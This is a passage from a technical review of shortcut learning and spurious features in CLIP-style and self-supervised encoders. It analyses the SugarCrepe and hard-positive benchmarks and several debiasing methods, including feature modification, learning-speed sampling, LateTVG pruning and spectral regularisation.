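Hsieh and colleagues checked whether tests of this kind require the image. They used two models that read only text. Vera scores how plausible a statement is, and the other model scores its grammar. In each test case, they took the caption with the higher score as the answer. A text-only model outperformed all 17 pretrained CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the four ARO tasks.

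| Test | Best CLIP model | Plausibility | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 53.9 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| Attributes | 63.4 | 82.6 | 58.4 |
| Word order, COCO | 44.9 | 59.8 | 74.3 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 52.5 | 63.5 | 76.3 |

The plausibility model also beat NegCLIP's 71% on attributes. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has matched the words to the image. The plausibility model's result shows that the shortcut was available in both training and the tests, but not that NegCLIP used it.

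To remove it, Hsieh and colleagues built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, in three steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT to change COCO captions in ways that kept them grammatical and sensible. For a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the older rules produce a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT's version has an elephant behind a fence looking at a woman.
2. They checked the new captions by hand and discarded any that still described the image.
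3. They measured how much higher each text-only model scored the true caption than the false one. For every group of cases in which these differences favoured the true caption, they kept an equal number in which the differences were equally large but favoured the false one.

The last step reduces both text-only models to about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their two measures may miss other textual cues, so some could remain.

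They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with different kinds of constructed negatives. The table compares percentage accuracy on negatives made by the older rules and on SugarCrepe. Both tests use COCO captions as the correct captions.

| Negatives in training | Swaps, old rules | Swaps, SugarCrepe | Replacements, old rules | Replacements, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.8 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 84.8 |
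| Swapped words | 94.5 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| Replaced words | 90.0 | 74.9 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Added "no" or "not" | 68.9 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 85.0 |

Training on swapped words raised accuracy on swaps by 25.7 points when the old rules generated the test negatives, but by 5.4 points on SugarCrepe. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replacements by 17.5 points on the rule-generated negatives and 3.5 points on SugarCrepe. About a fifth of each gain remained. Style may explain some of the difference, rather than artefacts, because ChatGPT wrote SugarCrepe's captions and they don't read like the negatives used in training. Still, the 5.4-point gain on swaps is smaller than the 7.6 points that CLIP gained from fine-tuning on COCO with no constructed negatives. People got 99.5% of the SugarCrepe swaps right.

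Negation gives the clearest example of a shortcut. The encoder trained on captions with an added "no" or "not" rejected 99.5% of such captions, against 61.2% for the encoder trained without them, but it improved by less than 1.3 points on every other test in the comparison. It could have reached 99.5% by treating every "no" or "not" as a sign of a false caption. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because a model can identify the false caption from these words alone.

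An encoder with that shortcut would also reject true captions that contain "not". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that retrieval scores may not reveal such a problem, because they mix understanding of negation with ordinary content matching. In its experiments, some models fine-tuned on synthetic negation data collapsed and matched texts with unrelated images.

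### Harmless rewordings

SugarCrepe tests only whether an encoder rejects false captions. An encoder that has learned to detect altered captions should also reject altered captions that are still true. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) with "hard positives", captions with a small change that keeps the meaning. For "white horse in field", the hard negative is "white horse out of field" and the hard positive is "white horse within field". For swaps, they switched two phrases but kept each adjective with its noun, as in "the open door and the crouched cat".

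Their test set has 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. The usual test requires the original caption to score higher than the hard negative. The stricter test requires both the original caption and the hard positive to score higher than the hard negative. The table shows accuracy in per cent. DAC-LLM is another fine-tuned version of CLIP, trained on several machine-written descriptions of each image and on hard negatives with replaced phrases.

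| Encoder | Replacements, usual | Replacements, stricter | Swaps, usual | Swaps, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |

DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP on replacements shrank from 26 points to 2. It ranked the false caption between the two true ones in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for CLIP. For a photograph of brown grass, a hard-negative model scored "brown grass" highest at 0.152, but it scored the false caption "blue grass" (0.143) above "chestnut grass" (0.134).

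Kamath and colleagues attribute this to training in which every small change to a caption makes it false. The encoder can then lower the loss by detecting any change, whether or not the meaning is different. On replacements, DAC-LLM's average scores were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for hard negatives and 0.131 for hard positives. Harmless rewordings therefore scored slightly lower than false captions, which fits this explanation.

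Even the original captions scored lower than under CLIP, where they averaged 0.234. Developers use such scores to filter image-caption pairs from the web, and a cut-off chosen for CLIP would discard many good pairs if applied to these lower scores.

Kamath and colleagues also argue that the sensitivity carries over from one type of change to another, but the evidence is weak. Encoders trained on replacements ranked the two true captions inconsistently in 23.2% of the swap cases, compared with 21.7% for CLIP. Encoders trained on swaps were more consistent than CLIP on replacements.

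The paper gives most weight to the drop in accuracy from the usual test to the stricter one, which reaches 38.7 points. This drop overstates the harm, because the stricter test adds a condition that lowers even the accuracy of guessing by 17 points. On the stricter test, five of the seven hard-negative encoders from earlier work beat CLIP on replacements, and six beat it on swaps. NegCLIP kept 5.3 points of its 7.0-point lead over CLIP on replacements and 7.1 of 10.4 on swaps. Some of that lead may come from ordinary fine-tuning, because the comparison is with the original CLIP. But hard negatives do seem to have taught these encoders something about word order and attributes, along with a tendency to reject altered captions.

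### Hard positives in training

The obvious remedy is to include harmless changes in training, so that a changed caption is no longer always false. Kamath and colleagues used a language model, Llama 2, to write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions. Adding the originals and one hard negative for each gave 1,775,259 training captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on the full set and, for comparison, on the set without the hard positives. The last two columns show how often the encoder ranked one true caption above the false one and the other below it. All figures are percentages.

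| Training | Replacements, stricter | Swaps, stricter | Inconsistent, replacements | Inconsistent, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | 55.7 | 60.5 | 21.0 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 58.0 | 61.1 | 16.9 | 22.9 |

Hard positives helped modestly on every measure except the usual test, where accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.0% on replacements and from 74.3% to 73.2% on swaps. This drop would be expected if part of the earlier accuracy came from detecting changes. People got at least 97% right on the stricter test, so most of the problem remains.

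Hard positives can't substitute for hard negatives. An encoder trained on hard positives alone scored only 49.8% on replacements in the stricter test, since it could learn that changes never matter. The benefit also depended on the type of change. Training with only swaps, both harmless and harmful, gave 51.6% on replacements, and training with only replacements gave 55.6% on swaps. A developer would therefore have to anticipate the kinds of harmless change users will make.

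Freer paraphrases are easier to collect, but Kamath and colleagues found that they were no substitute. They suggest that these paraphrases differ too much from the original to teach an encoder which small changes matter. Their results don't fully support their claim that paraphrases make encoders more sensitive to harmless changes. In the one comparison that isolates the effect, the share of inconsistent rankings rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps but fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements.

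Another option is to clean the negatives themselves. Hsieh and colleagues used text-only models to balance a test set, and the same procedure could filter training negatives, although they did not try this. A stricter design pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words. Each caption is true of one image and false of the other, so a model can't identify the right answer from the text alone. Winoground, a hand-made test set, uses this design but has only 400 examples. Suitable pairs of images are much harder to find than swapped captions are to generate.

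### Cues planted in matching pairs

An incidental cue can also come from the positives. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave each photograph its own number, which they laid over the image as handwritten digits and added to the end of its captions. The number is unrelated to the scene, but it is enough to match the photograph to its captions. This setup adapts the experiments of Chen, Luo and Li, who added random bits to images.

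Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both matched images and captions perfectly when the test pairs also had numbers. Without numbers, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. They conclude that CLIP had suppressed features it already had. The matching score can't show whether CLIP had lost those features or only gave the numbers more weight. Testing that would require a probe.

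When only the images or only the captions had numbers, CLIP's score did not fall and VSE++'s fell slightly at most, so the numbers did not simply hide the picture. A number in the captions alone does not help matching, because right and wrong captions both have one. If only the wrong captions had one, it would be a perfect cue, as bad grammar is for an encoder trained on ungrammatical negatives.

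Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds a second loss, which requires that the encoder's representation of a caption can be converted into a separate language model's representation of it, so the encoder can't discard the words in favour of the number. This clearly reduced CLIP's drop in accuracy when numbers were planted, but brought no improvement when they weren't. The second remedy alters the features that the encoder currently uses to tell pairs apart, and it also helped only in part. Neither brought the encoders back to the level they reached when trained without planted numbers.

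## What helps when the spurious feature is unknown?

The second remedy Bleeker and colleagues tried didn't require knowing that the planted cue was a number, because it acted on whatever features the encoder was using at the time. Developers of general-purpose encoders usually can't tell which feature will turn out to be spurious, and they have no labels for it. Methods for this situation rely on an assumption about how spurious features behave during training. If the assumption is wrong, the method may weaken the core feature or have no effect.

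### Moving the outputs to raise the loss

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification as a remedy after finding that harder negatives improve some features while weakening others. They wanted an encoder to learn new features while keeping the old ones. Their method assumes that the encoder relies too much on the features it currently uses to find the positive.

At each training step, the program computes the outputs for the anchor, the positive and the negatives. It then moves the positive's output and each negative's output by a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss most, and updates the encoder to reduce the average of the loss from the original outputs and the loss from the moved outputs. The method changes outputs instead of images because changing a car's pose by editing pixels would be very hard.

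The moves have a simple form. Call the anchor's output v, the positive's v⁺ and a negative's v⁻. All have length 1, so the similarity of two outputs is their dot product. The loss rises with the similarity between v and v⁻, which grows fastest if v⁻ moves in the direction of v. The worst move for a negative is therefore to v⁻ + εv. The loss falls as the positive becomes more similar to the anchor, so the worst move for the positive is to v⁺ − εv. Since v · v = 1, the new similarities are

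$$v\cdot(v^- + \varepsilon v) = s^- + \varepsilon, \qquad v\cdot(v^+ - \varepsilon v) = s^+ - \varepsilon$$

and InfoNCE becomes

$$L_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The program therefore only has to subtract ε from the positive's similarity and add it to the negatives' similarities, which takes two lines of code. With ε at 0.1, the similarities in the first worked example change from 0.8 to 0.7 for the positive, from 0.6 to 0.7 for the second cow, and from 0.1 to 0.2 for the camel. The positive and the second cow now have equal similarities. The positive's probability falls from 52% to 42%, and the loss rises from 0.65 to 0.86.

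Every negative gets the same ε, so the second cow still receives 73% of the push on the negatives. The method keeps training on anchors that the encoder already handles well, whereas a hard-negative sampler shifts weight from one negative to another. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 1, one negative has 0.8 and 1,000 others have 0. At a temperature of 0.05, the ordinary loss gives the positive a probability of 98%, which leaves little to correct. With ε at 0.1, the probability drops to 50% and the push becomes about 28 times as strong. At a temperature of 0.5, the positive's probability is below 1% with or without ε, so the push hardly differs.

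Robinson and colleagues tested the method on Trifeature at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and three runs per setting. The linear probe's accuracy improved on colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures, which is better than a trade-off between features. The improvement at 0.5 is puzzling, because the formula predicts almost no change there with about 1,000 negatives.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method raised MoCo's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1% with ε at 0.05, and to 80.9% and 80.7% with larger values. These gains are small, but they are averages over five runs. On other photographs, training on the altered loss alone averaged 76.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary loss. Combining the two losses did better than either alone, which Robinson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model learns complementary features from them. On lung scans,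 a linear model could predict 61.5% of the variation in a breathing test, up from 56.6%.

They also examined which kind of feature had improved. They altered the pixels of each training image slightly, until a classifier on the encoder assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then trained new classifiers on the altered images, some with the original labels and some with the randomly chosen ones. Classifiers trained with the random labels can learn only from the faint pixel patterns, and here the method did no better than SimCLR (55.5% compared with 56.7%). It did better than SimCLR with the original labels, so the method seems to improve features that survive small changes to the pixels.

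None of these main experiments measured worst-group accuracy or involved a spurious association. Zhu and colleagues later tried the method on corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% of the images aligned. It raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.08% to between 44.72% and 45.41%, depending on ε. A method that slightly improves many features may therefore do little against one strong association.

The assumption fails if the encoder already relies on the core feature. Robinson and colleagues examined what the moves remove by finding the real ImageNet photograph closest to a moved output. For a picture of a car, a move of 0.1 led to a different car with a similar pose and colour. At 0.2, the pose and colour changed, and at 1 the type of vehicle changed too. Large moves therefore remove the kind of information that a later task is likely to need. The unaltered half of the loss gives some protection. An encoder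 can also satisfy the stricter loss by separating images further along the feature it already uses, without learning a new one.

### Sampling the images that are learned slowly

Zhu and colleagues change how often each image appears in training. As described earlier, they had found that two views of an aligned image become similar sooner than two views of a conflicting one. They therefore use slow learning as a substitute for a label that marks an image as conflicting. Their method, learning-speed aware sampling, works as follows:

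1. Train as usual for a few epochs, so that the encoder has learned some features.
2. For each image, measure the similarity between the outputs for its two views, and keep a running average over epochs. This is its learning speed, s.
3. Find a threshold s* near the bottom of the range, such as the speed that only 1% or 10% of the images fall below.
4. Give each image the weight s* − γ(s − s*), or zero if this is negative, and draw images for later batches in proportion to their weights.
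5. Recompute the weights every few epochs.

With γ at 10, the value Zhu and colleagues used, weights fall steeply above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, an image with a speed of 0.78 has a weight of 1.0, while one at 0.84 has a weight of 0.4. Any image above 0.88 gets a weight of zero, and the encoder doesn't train on it again until an update raises its weight.

The table shows how many percentage points the sampling added to accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with drawing all images equally often.

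| Method | 95% aligned | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 3.94 | 3.89 | 1.81 | 1.18 |
| Barlow Twins | 3.65 | 3.32 | 3.86 | 2.97 |
| SimSiam | 2.84 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| DINO | 1.94 | 2.53 | 2.69 | 2.52 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons. The sampling raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.08% to 48.02% at the weakest association, but only from 22.99% to 24.17% at the strongest, where there are very few conflicting images to draw more often. Increasing the share of aligned images from 95% to 98% lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 7.5 points, about twice what the sampling restores.

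Zhu and colleagues also compare the result with JTT, which needs class labels. They list JTT accuracies of 24.73%, 26.90%, 33.40% and 42.20%, evidently ordered from the strongest association to the weakest. Their method beats JTT at three of the four settings, but so does plain SimCLR. When the association is 99.5%, JTT is slightly better than both.

The improvements were smaller on real images. In CelebA, the share of blond men that the probe identified rose by 1.7 points and the share of blond women by 1.3, so the gap barely changed. For chest X-rays, AUC rose by 1.1 points for patients over 90 and by 1.2 for younger ones. The sampling seems to have made these encoders slightly better for both groups in each dataset, without making them much less biased.

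In a further test on the X-rays, Zhu and colleagues added a second association by removing 90% of the men without medical findings from the training set, so that both sex and age were correlated with the diagnosis. The sampling method raised AUC for men from 76.4% to 77.6%, and the share of correct no-finding labels among the oldest patients from 32.7% to 34.7%. One run can therefore help against two associations, which is an advantage over matching on a single known attribute.

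Slow learning can have other causes. A blurred photograph, an unusual pose or an object that random crops often cut off may also keep two views apart, whatever the background. The sampler would then favor difficult images instead of conflicting ones. In CelebA, learning speed did shift sampling in the right direction, since blond men typically received higher sampling probabilities than blond women. But if the core feature were easier to learn than the spurious one, or if there were no conflicting images, learning speed would provide no useful information about the association.

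### Why did balancing the known groups fail?

It is odd that guessing the groups helps when using the true groups doesn't. Hamidieh and colleagues had the group labels, yet repeating images from the smaller groups helped SimSiam only a little on CelebA and lowered its score by 19 points on Spurious CIFAR-10. They also matched the group sizes to those of the validation set, which raised worst-group accuracy by 3.0 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by 1.7 to 8.7 points on the other four data sets.

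Different data can't be the whole explanation, because spurious CIFAR-10 and corrupted CIFAR-10 use the same underlying photographs. They differ mainly in the cue, which is a set of coloured lines in the first and a type of noise in the second.

The probes may explain part of the difference in results. Zhu and colleagues used a biased probe, whose accuracy rises if an encoder merely gives the core feature more weight relative to the noise, so a balanced probe might have shown a smaller gain. But the type of probe doesn't explain the 19-point fall, because Hamidieh and colleagues used a balanced probe both with and without resampling.

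Resampling can help SimSiam, which gained between 1.0 and 2.8 points from learning-speed sampling, though from a very low baseline.

The sampling rule is a more likely cause. If 95% of a class is aligned, equalising its two groups by repetition means showing each conflicting image 19 times as often as each aligned one throughout training. On Spurious CIFAR-10, this lowered average accuracy from 75.0% to 57.4%, nearly as large a fall as in the worst group. The encoder became worse overall, as one would expect if it had seen too few different images. Learning-speed sampling lets the encoder learn from all the images first, and it reduces an image's weight again once its views have become similar.

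Comparing both sampling rules on the same data, with the same method and a balanced probe, would settle the question, but neither study does this. Even a good rule is limited, because changing how often images appear doesn't change what the two views of each image share.

### Pruning the last layers

Hamidieh and colleagues proposed a way to change what the views share without knowing which part of the image to alter. They call it LateTVG, for "late-layer transformation-based view generation". It alters the encoder that processes one of the views:

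1. Make two augmented views of an image in the usual way.
2. Pass the first view through the encoder.
3. Pass the second view through a copy of the encoder in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero, a step called pruning.
4. Update the encoder so that the two outputs become more similar, and recompute the pruned copy as training goes on.
5. After training, keep the unpruned encoder.

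The method's two settings are the layer where pruning starts and the share of weights it affects. The paper's text defines this share as the weights to prune, but its formula defines it as the weights to keep, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which is meant. Pruning adds very little computation.

The method relies on two ideas. The first is that the last layers hold the high-level features that distinguish groups, so changing those layers can disturb the spurious feature. The second comes from supervised networks, where pruning reduces accuracy more on rare examples than on common ones. If the same is true here, the pruned copy will lose information about the conflicting images first. Its outputs for those images will then differ more from the original network's, so those images will contribute more to the loss.

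Neither idea separates spurious features from core ones. Hamidieh and colleagues expect both kinds to be in the last layers, so pruning could disturb the animal's features just as much. An easy cue such as colour may also remain in the earlier layers, which aren't pruned. Both outputs would then still contain it, and the loss would not discourage it.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. For SimSiam, it gives both the best pruning setting and the mean of the five best.

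| Data set | SimSiam | LateTVG, best | LateTVG, mean of five | SimCLR | LateTVG, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 59.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The most striking figure, the rise in worst-group accuracy from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift, can't be right as published, because the paper gives the same method an average accuracy of 70.1% on that dataset, and an average can't be lower than the accuracy of the worst group. The same problem affects coloured MNIST (an average of 80.6% and a worst group of 83.1%) and Waterbirds (54.8% and 56.3%). Perhaps the averages and the worst-group accuracies come from different runs.

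The means over the five best settings are a better guide because they don't have this problem. By that measure, LateTVG gains 18 points on MetaShift, 11 on Spurious CIFAR-10 and about 4 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and loses 3.5 on coloured MNIST. SimCLR's gain on MetaShift, from 45.5% to 59.3%, is similar in size. These are still among the largest improvements any method in this field has achieved without group labels in pretraining. But the MetaShift result remains far below the 83.5% of a network trained with labels, and the probe still performs close to chance on Waterbirds.

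Hamidieh and colleagues also trained probes on MetaShift with unequal numbers of examples from each group. LateTVG outperformed the ordinary encoder except when examples from the smaller groups were extremely rare. It could therefore also help users whose labels are moderately biased.

### Did pruning remove the background?

Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether LateTVG works for the intended reason by repeating their connectivity measurement, which uses a classifier's error rate to measure how easily it confuses two groups. Each cell gives the error rate in per cent for SimSiam, then for LateTVG.

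| Data set | Same attribute, different class | Same class, different attribute | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 18.9, 15.8 | 15.7, 17.9 | 8.3, 8.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 37.3, 34.8 | 3.2, 3.8 | 2.7, 3.0 |
| MetaShift | 28.6, 27.3 | 21.4, 27.3 | 21.8, 21.3 |
| Waterbirds | 44.9, 44.6 | 9.4, 13.5 | 8.4, 12.8 |

A fall in the first column means the encoder separates the classes better when the spurious attribute can't help, and a rise in the second means it separates the attribute less well. Results on all four data sets changed in these directions, and CelebA improved in both respects.

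On Waterbirds, the confusion between land birds and water birds hardly changed, while the two pairs with different backgrounds both became harder to separate, by similar amounts. The encoder seems to have lost some information about the background but learned almost nothing more about birds. On MetaShift, the confusion between cats and dogs in the same setting fell by only 1.3 points, which is further reason to doubt a 37-point gain in worst-group accuracy.

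Results on Hard ImageNet, where an object's surroundings help identify it, are also ambiguous. With the mildest pruning, accuracy on intact images fell from 79.5% to 78.0%, and accuracy with a rectangle painted over the object fell from 53.5% to 51.1%. With the strongest pruning, the two figures were 68.4% and 42.4%. Hamidieh and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy without the object as less reliance on the surroundings. But the difference between the two figures, which measures the object's contribution, stayed at 26 or 27 points throughout. When the object was covered with pieces of its surroundings instead, the difference grew by 1 to 4.5 points, so pruning may have a small benefit.

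### Spreading out the features, or squeezing them together

Spectral methods act directly on how a representation's variance is spread across its main directions, which implicit feature modification, learning-speed sampling and LateTVG don't measure. The list of these variances, from largest to smallest, is called the representation's spectrum. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger association leaves most of the variance in a few directions, and that their sampling made the spread more even.

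Ghanooni et al. identify an early reliance on the largest of these directions as the sign of a spurious feature. They add a term to the training objective that encourages equal variances. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, a workshop paper by Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues, supports the diagnosis with theory and experiments. It reports better robustness with SimCLR, and the later conference paper also reports consistent gains with SimSiam. Neither version needs any labels.

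A small calculation shows why an even spread could help. Suppose an encoder outputs +1 or −1 for the ground and +1 or −1 for the animal, and the two numbers match in aligned images, which make up 95% of the data. Their sum is ±2 for aligned images and 0 for conflicting ones, so its variance is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. Their difference is 0 for aligned images and ±2 for conflicting ones, so its variance is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The representation varies 19 times as much along the sum as along the difference, although both features have the same size.

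Making the variances equal stretches the difference by a factor of √19, or about 4.4, relative to the sum. Conflicting images then lie 4.4 times as far from the centre as aligned ones, so even a few of them in the probe's training data will strongly influence the probe. Rescaling after training, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, has the same effect. Equalising the variances during training could do more, because an encoder whose output must vary in many directions may need to learn features it would otherwise have left out.

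Equalising the variances may also fill those directions with noise, because it stretches noise as readily as it stretches a faint core feature. Wu and colleagues found that including directions with unreliable variances made their results erratic. The assumption that spurious features dominate the spectrum is also disputed. In *Spectral Disentanglement and Enhancement*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) start from almost the opposite assumption, that large encoders for images and text hold the information tasks need in a small subspace, with noise and spurious correlations in most of the remaining directions. If that is right, a flatter spectrum would strengthen the spurious features. Both accounts could hold for different data, the first for a small collection with one strong association and the second for a large collection with many weak ones.

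Suppressing one dominant direction is riskier than strengthening the others. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested a penalty on the share of total variance that lies along an estimated spurious direction. This penalty gave worst-group accuracies between 0.6% and 46.7% when combined with five training methods on CelebA. A different penalty, on the differences between groups within each class, gave between 61.1% and 82.8%. The first penalty reduced the measured bias the most, but it also removed information about the class. These results come from a single run and from networks that used labels, but the problem should be general because a direction that predicts the spurious attribute in biased data usually predicts the class too.

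Park and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, deliberately do the reverse. They also find that spurious attributes reduce the number of directions in which representations effectively vary, known as the effective rank. They use this to detect conflicting examples:

1. Train a first encoder with a term that lowers its effective rank even further, so that it has room for little more than the strongest features.
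2. Use this encoder to identify the examples in the later task that break the association. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature should get these wrong.
3. Train a second, main encoder in the ordinary way, and use the identified examples to correct the bias in the later task.

The two approaches are compatible because they apply to different encoders. Ghanooni et al. flatten the spectrum of the encoder they intend to keep, while Park and colleagues narrow the spectrum of an encoder used only as a detector, much as Jang and Wang used a deliberately biased encoder to weight negatives. A developer could in principle use a low-rank detector alongside a main encoder with a flattened spectrum.

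They also both work poorly if the core feature is the easiest one in the data, because that feature will then dominate the spectrum. The detector will pick out examples that are unusual in some other way, and flattening will reduce the relative weight of a feature that the task needs.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

All of these methods have settings to choose, such as ε, γ or the number of layers to prune. A developer who doesn't know the spurious feature can't measure worst-group accuracy, and choosing by average accuracy can select the wrong encoder. The ground-only classifier in the earlier test set has 95% accuracy on average and zero in its worst group, yet its average is higher than that of a classifier that recognises the animal 90% of the time in every group.

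*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* argues that methods presented as needing no bias labels still rely on group information for their best results. It adds that these methods assume every combination of class and attribute occurs in training. Hamidieh and colleagues similarly note that supervised methods such as JTT and Correct-N-Contrast train without group information but need it to select a model.

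LateTVG, Hamidieh and colleagues' own method, has the same problem. It uses no group labels in pretraining, but they report the best pruning setting for each data set, and for at least some of their analyses they chose that setting by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. They also used group labels to balance the probe's training data, though they did the same for the ordinary encoder.

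Choosing the best of many settings also inflates a result by chance. The search covered at least 15 settings, combining three to five layers with five pruning rates. If pruning had no effect and the results varied randomly, the best of 15 would on average be about 1.7 standard deviations above the true value. On Spurious CIFAR-10, the ordinary encoder's result has a margin of 8.9 points. If that is a standard deviation and also applies to the pruned encoders, chance alone would produce a gain of about 15 points, compared with the reported 18. The five best settings differ by much less than such large random variation would suggest, so pruning probably has a real effect, but a smaller one than the best result shows.

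The other methods have used group labels less, or at least less visibly. Robinson and colleagues kept ε at 0.1 throughout their Trifeature comparison, and every value from 0.05 to 0.2 improved average accuracy on ordinary photographs. Their method therefore needs little tuning, but its benefit under a spurious association was also small. Zhu and colleagues used the same γ for all three data sets, with a threshold at 1% for corrupted CIFAR-10 and 10% for the other two. They don't explain how they chose these values. On CelebA, changing the threshold made little difference, but halving γ from 10 to 5 made the results worse.

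A developer with no group labels would have to fix the pruning settings in advance. This would have been safe for LateTVG on MetaShift, where every setting improved worst-group accuracy. On coloured MNIST, even the five best settings were worse on average than no pruning.
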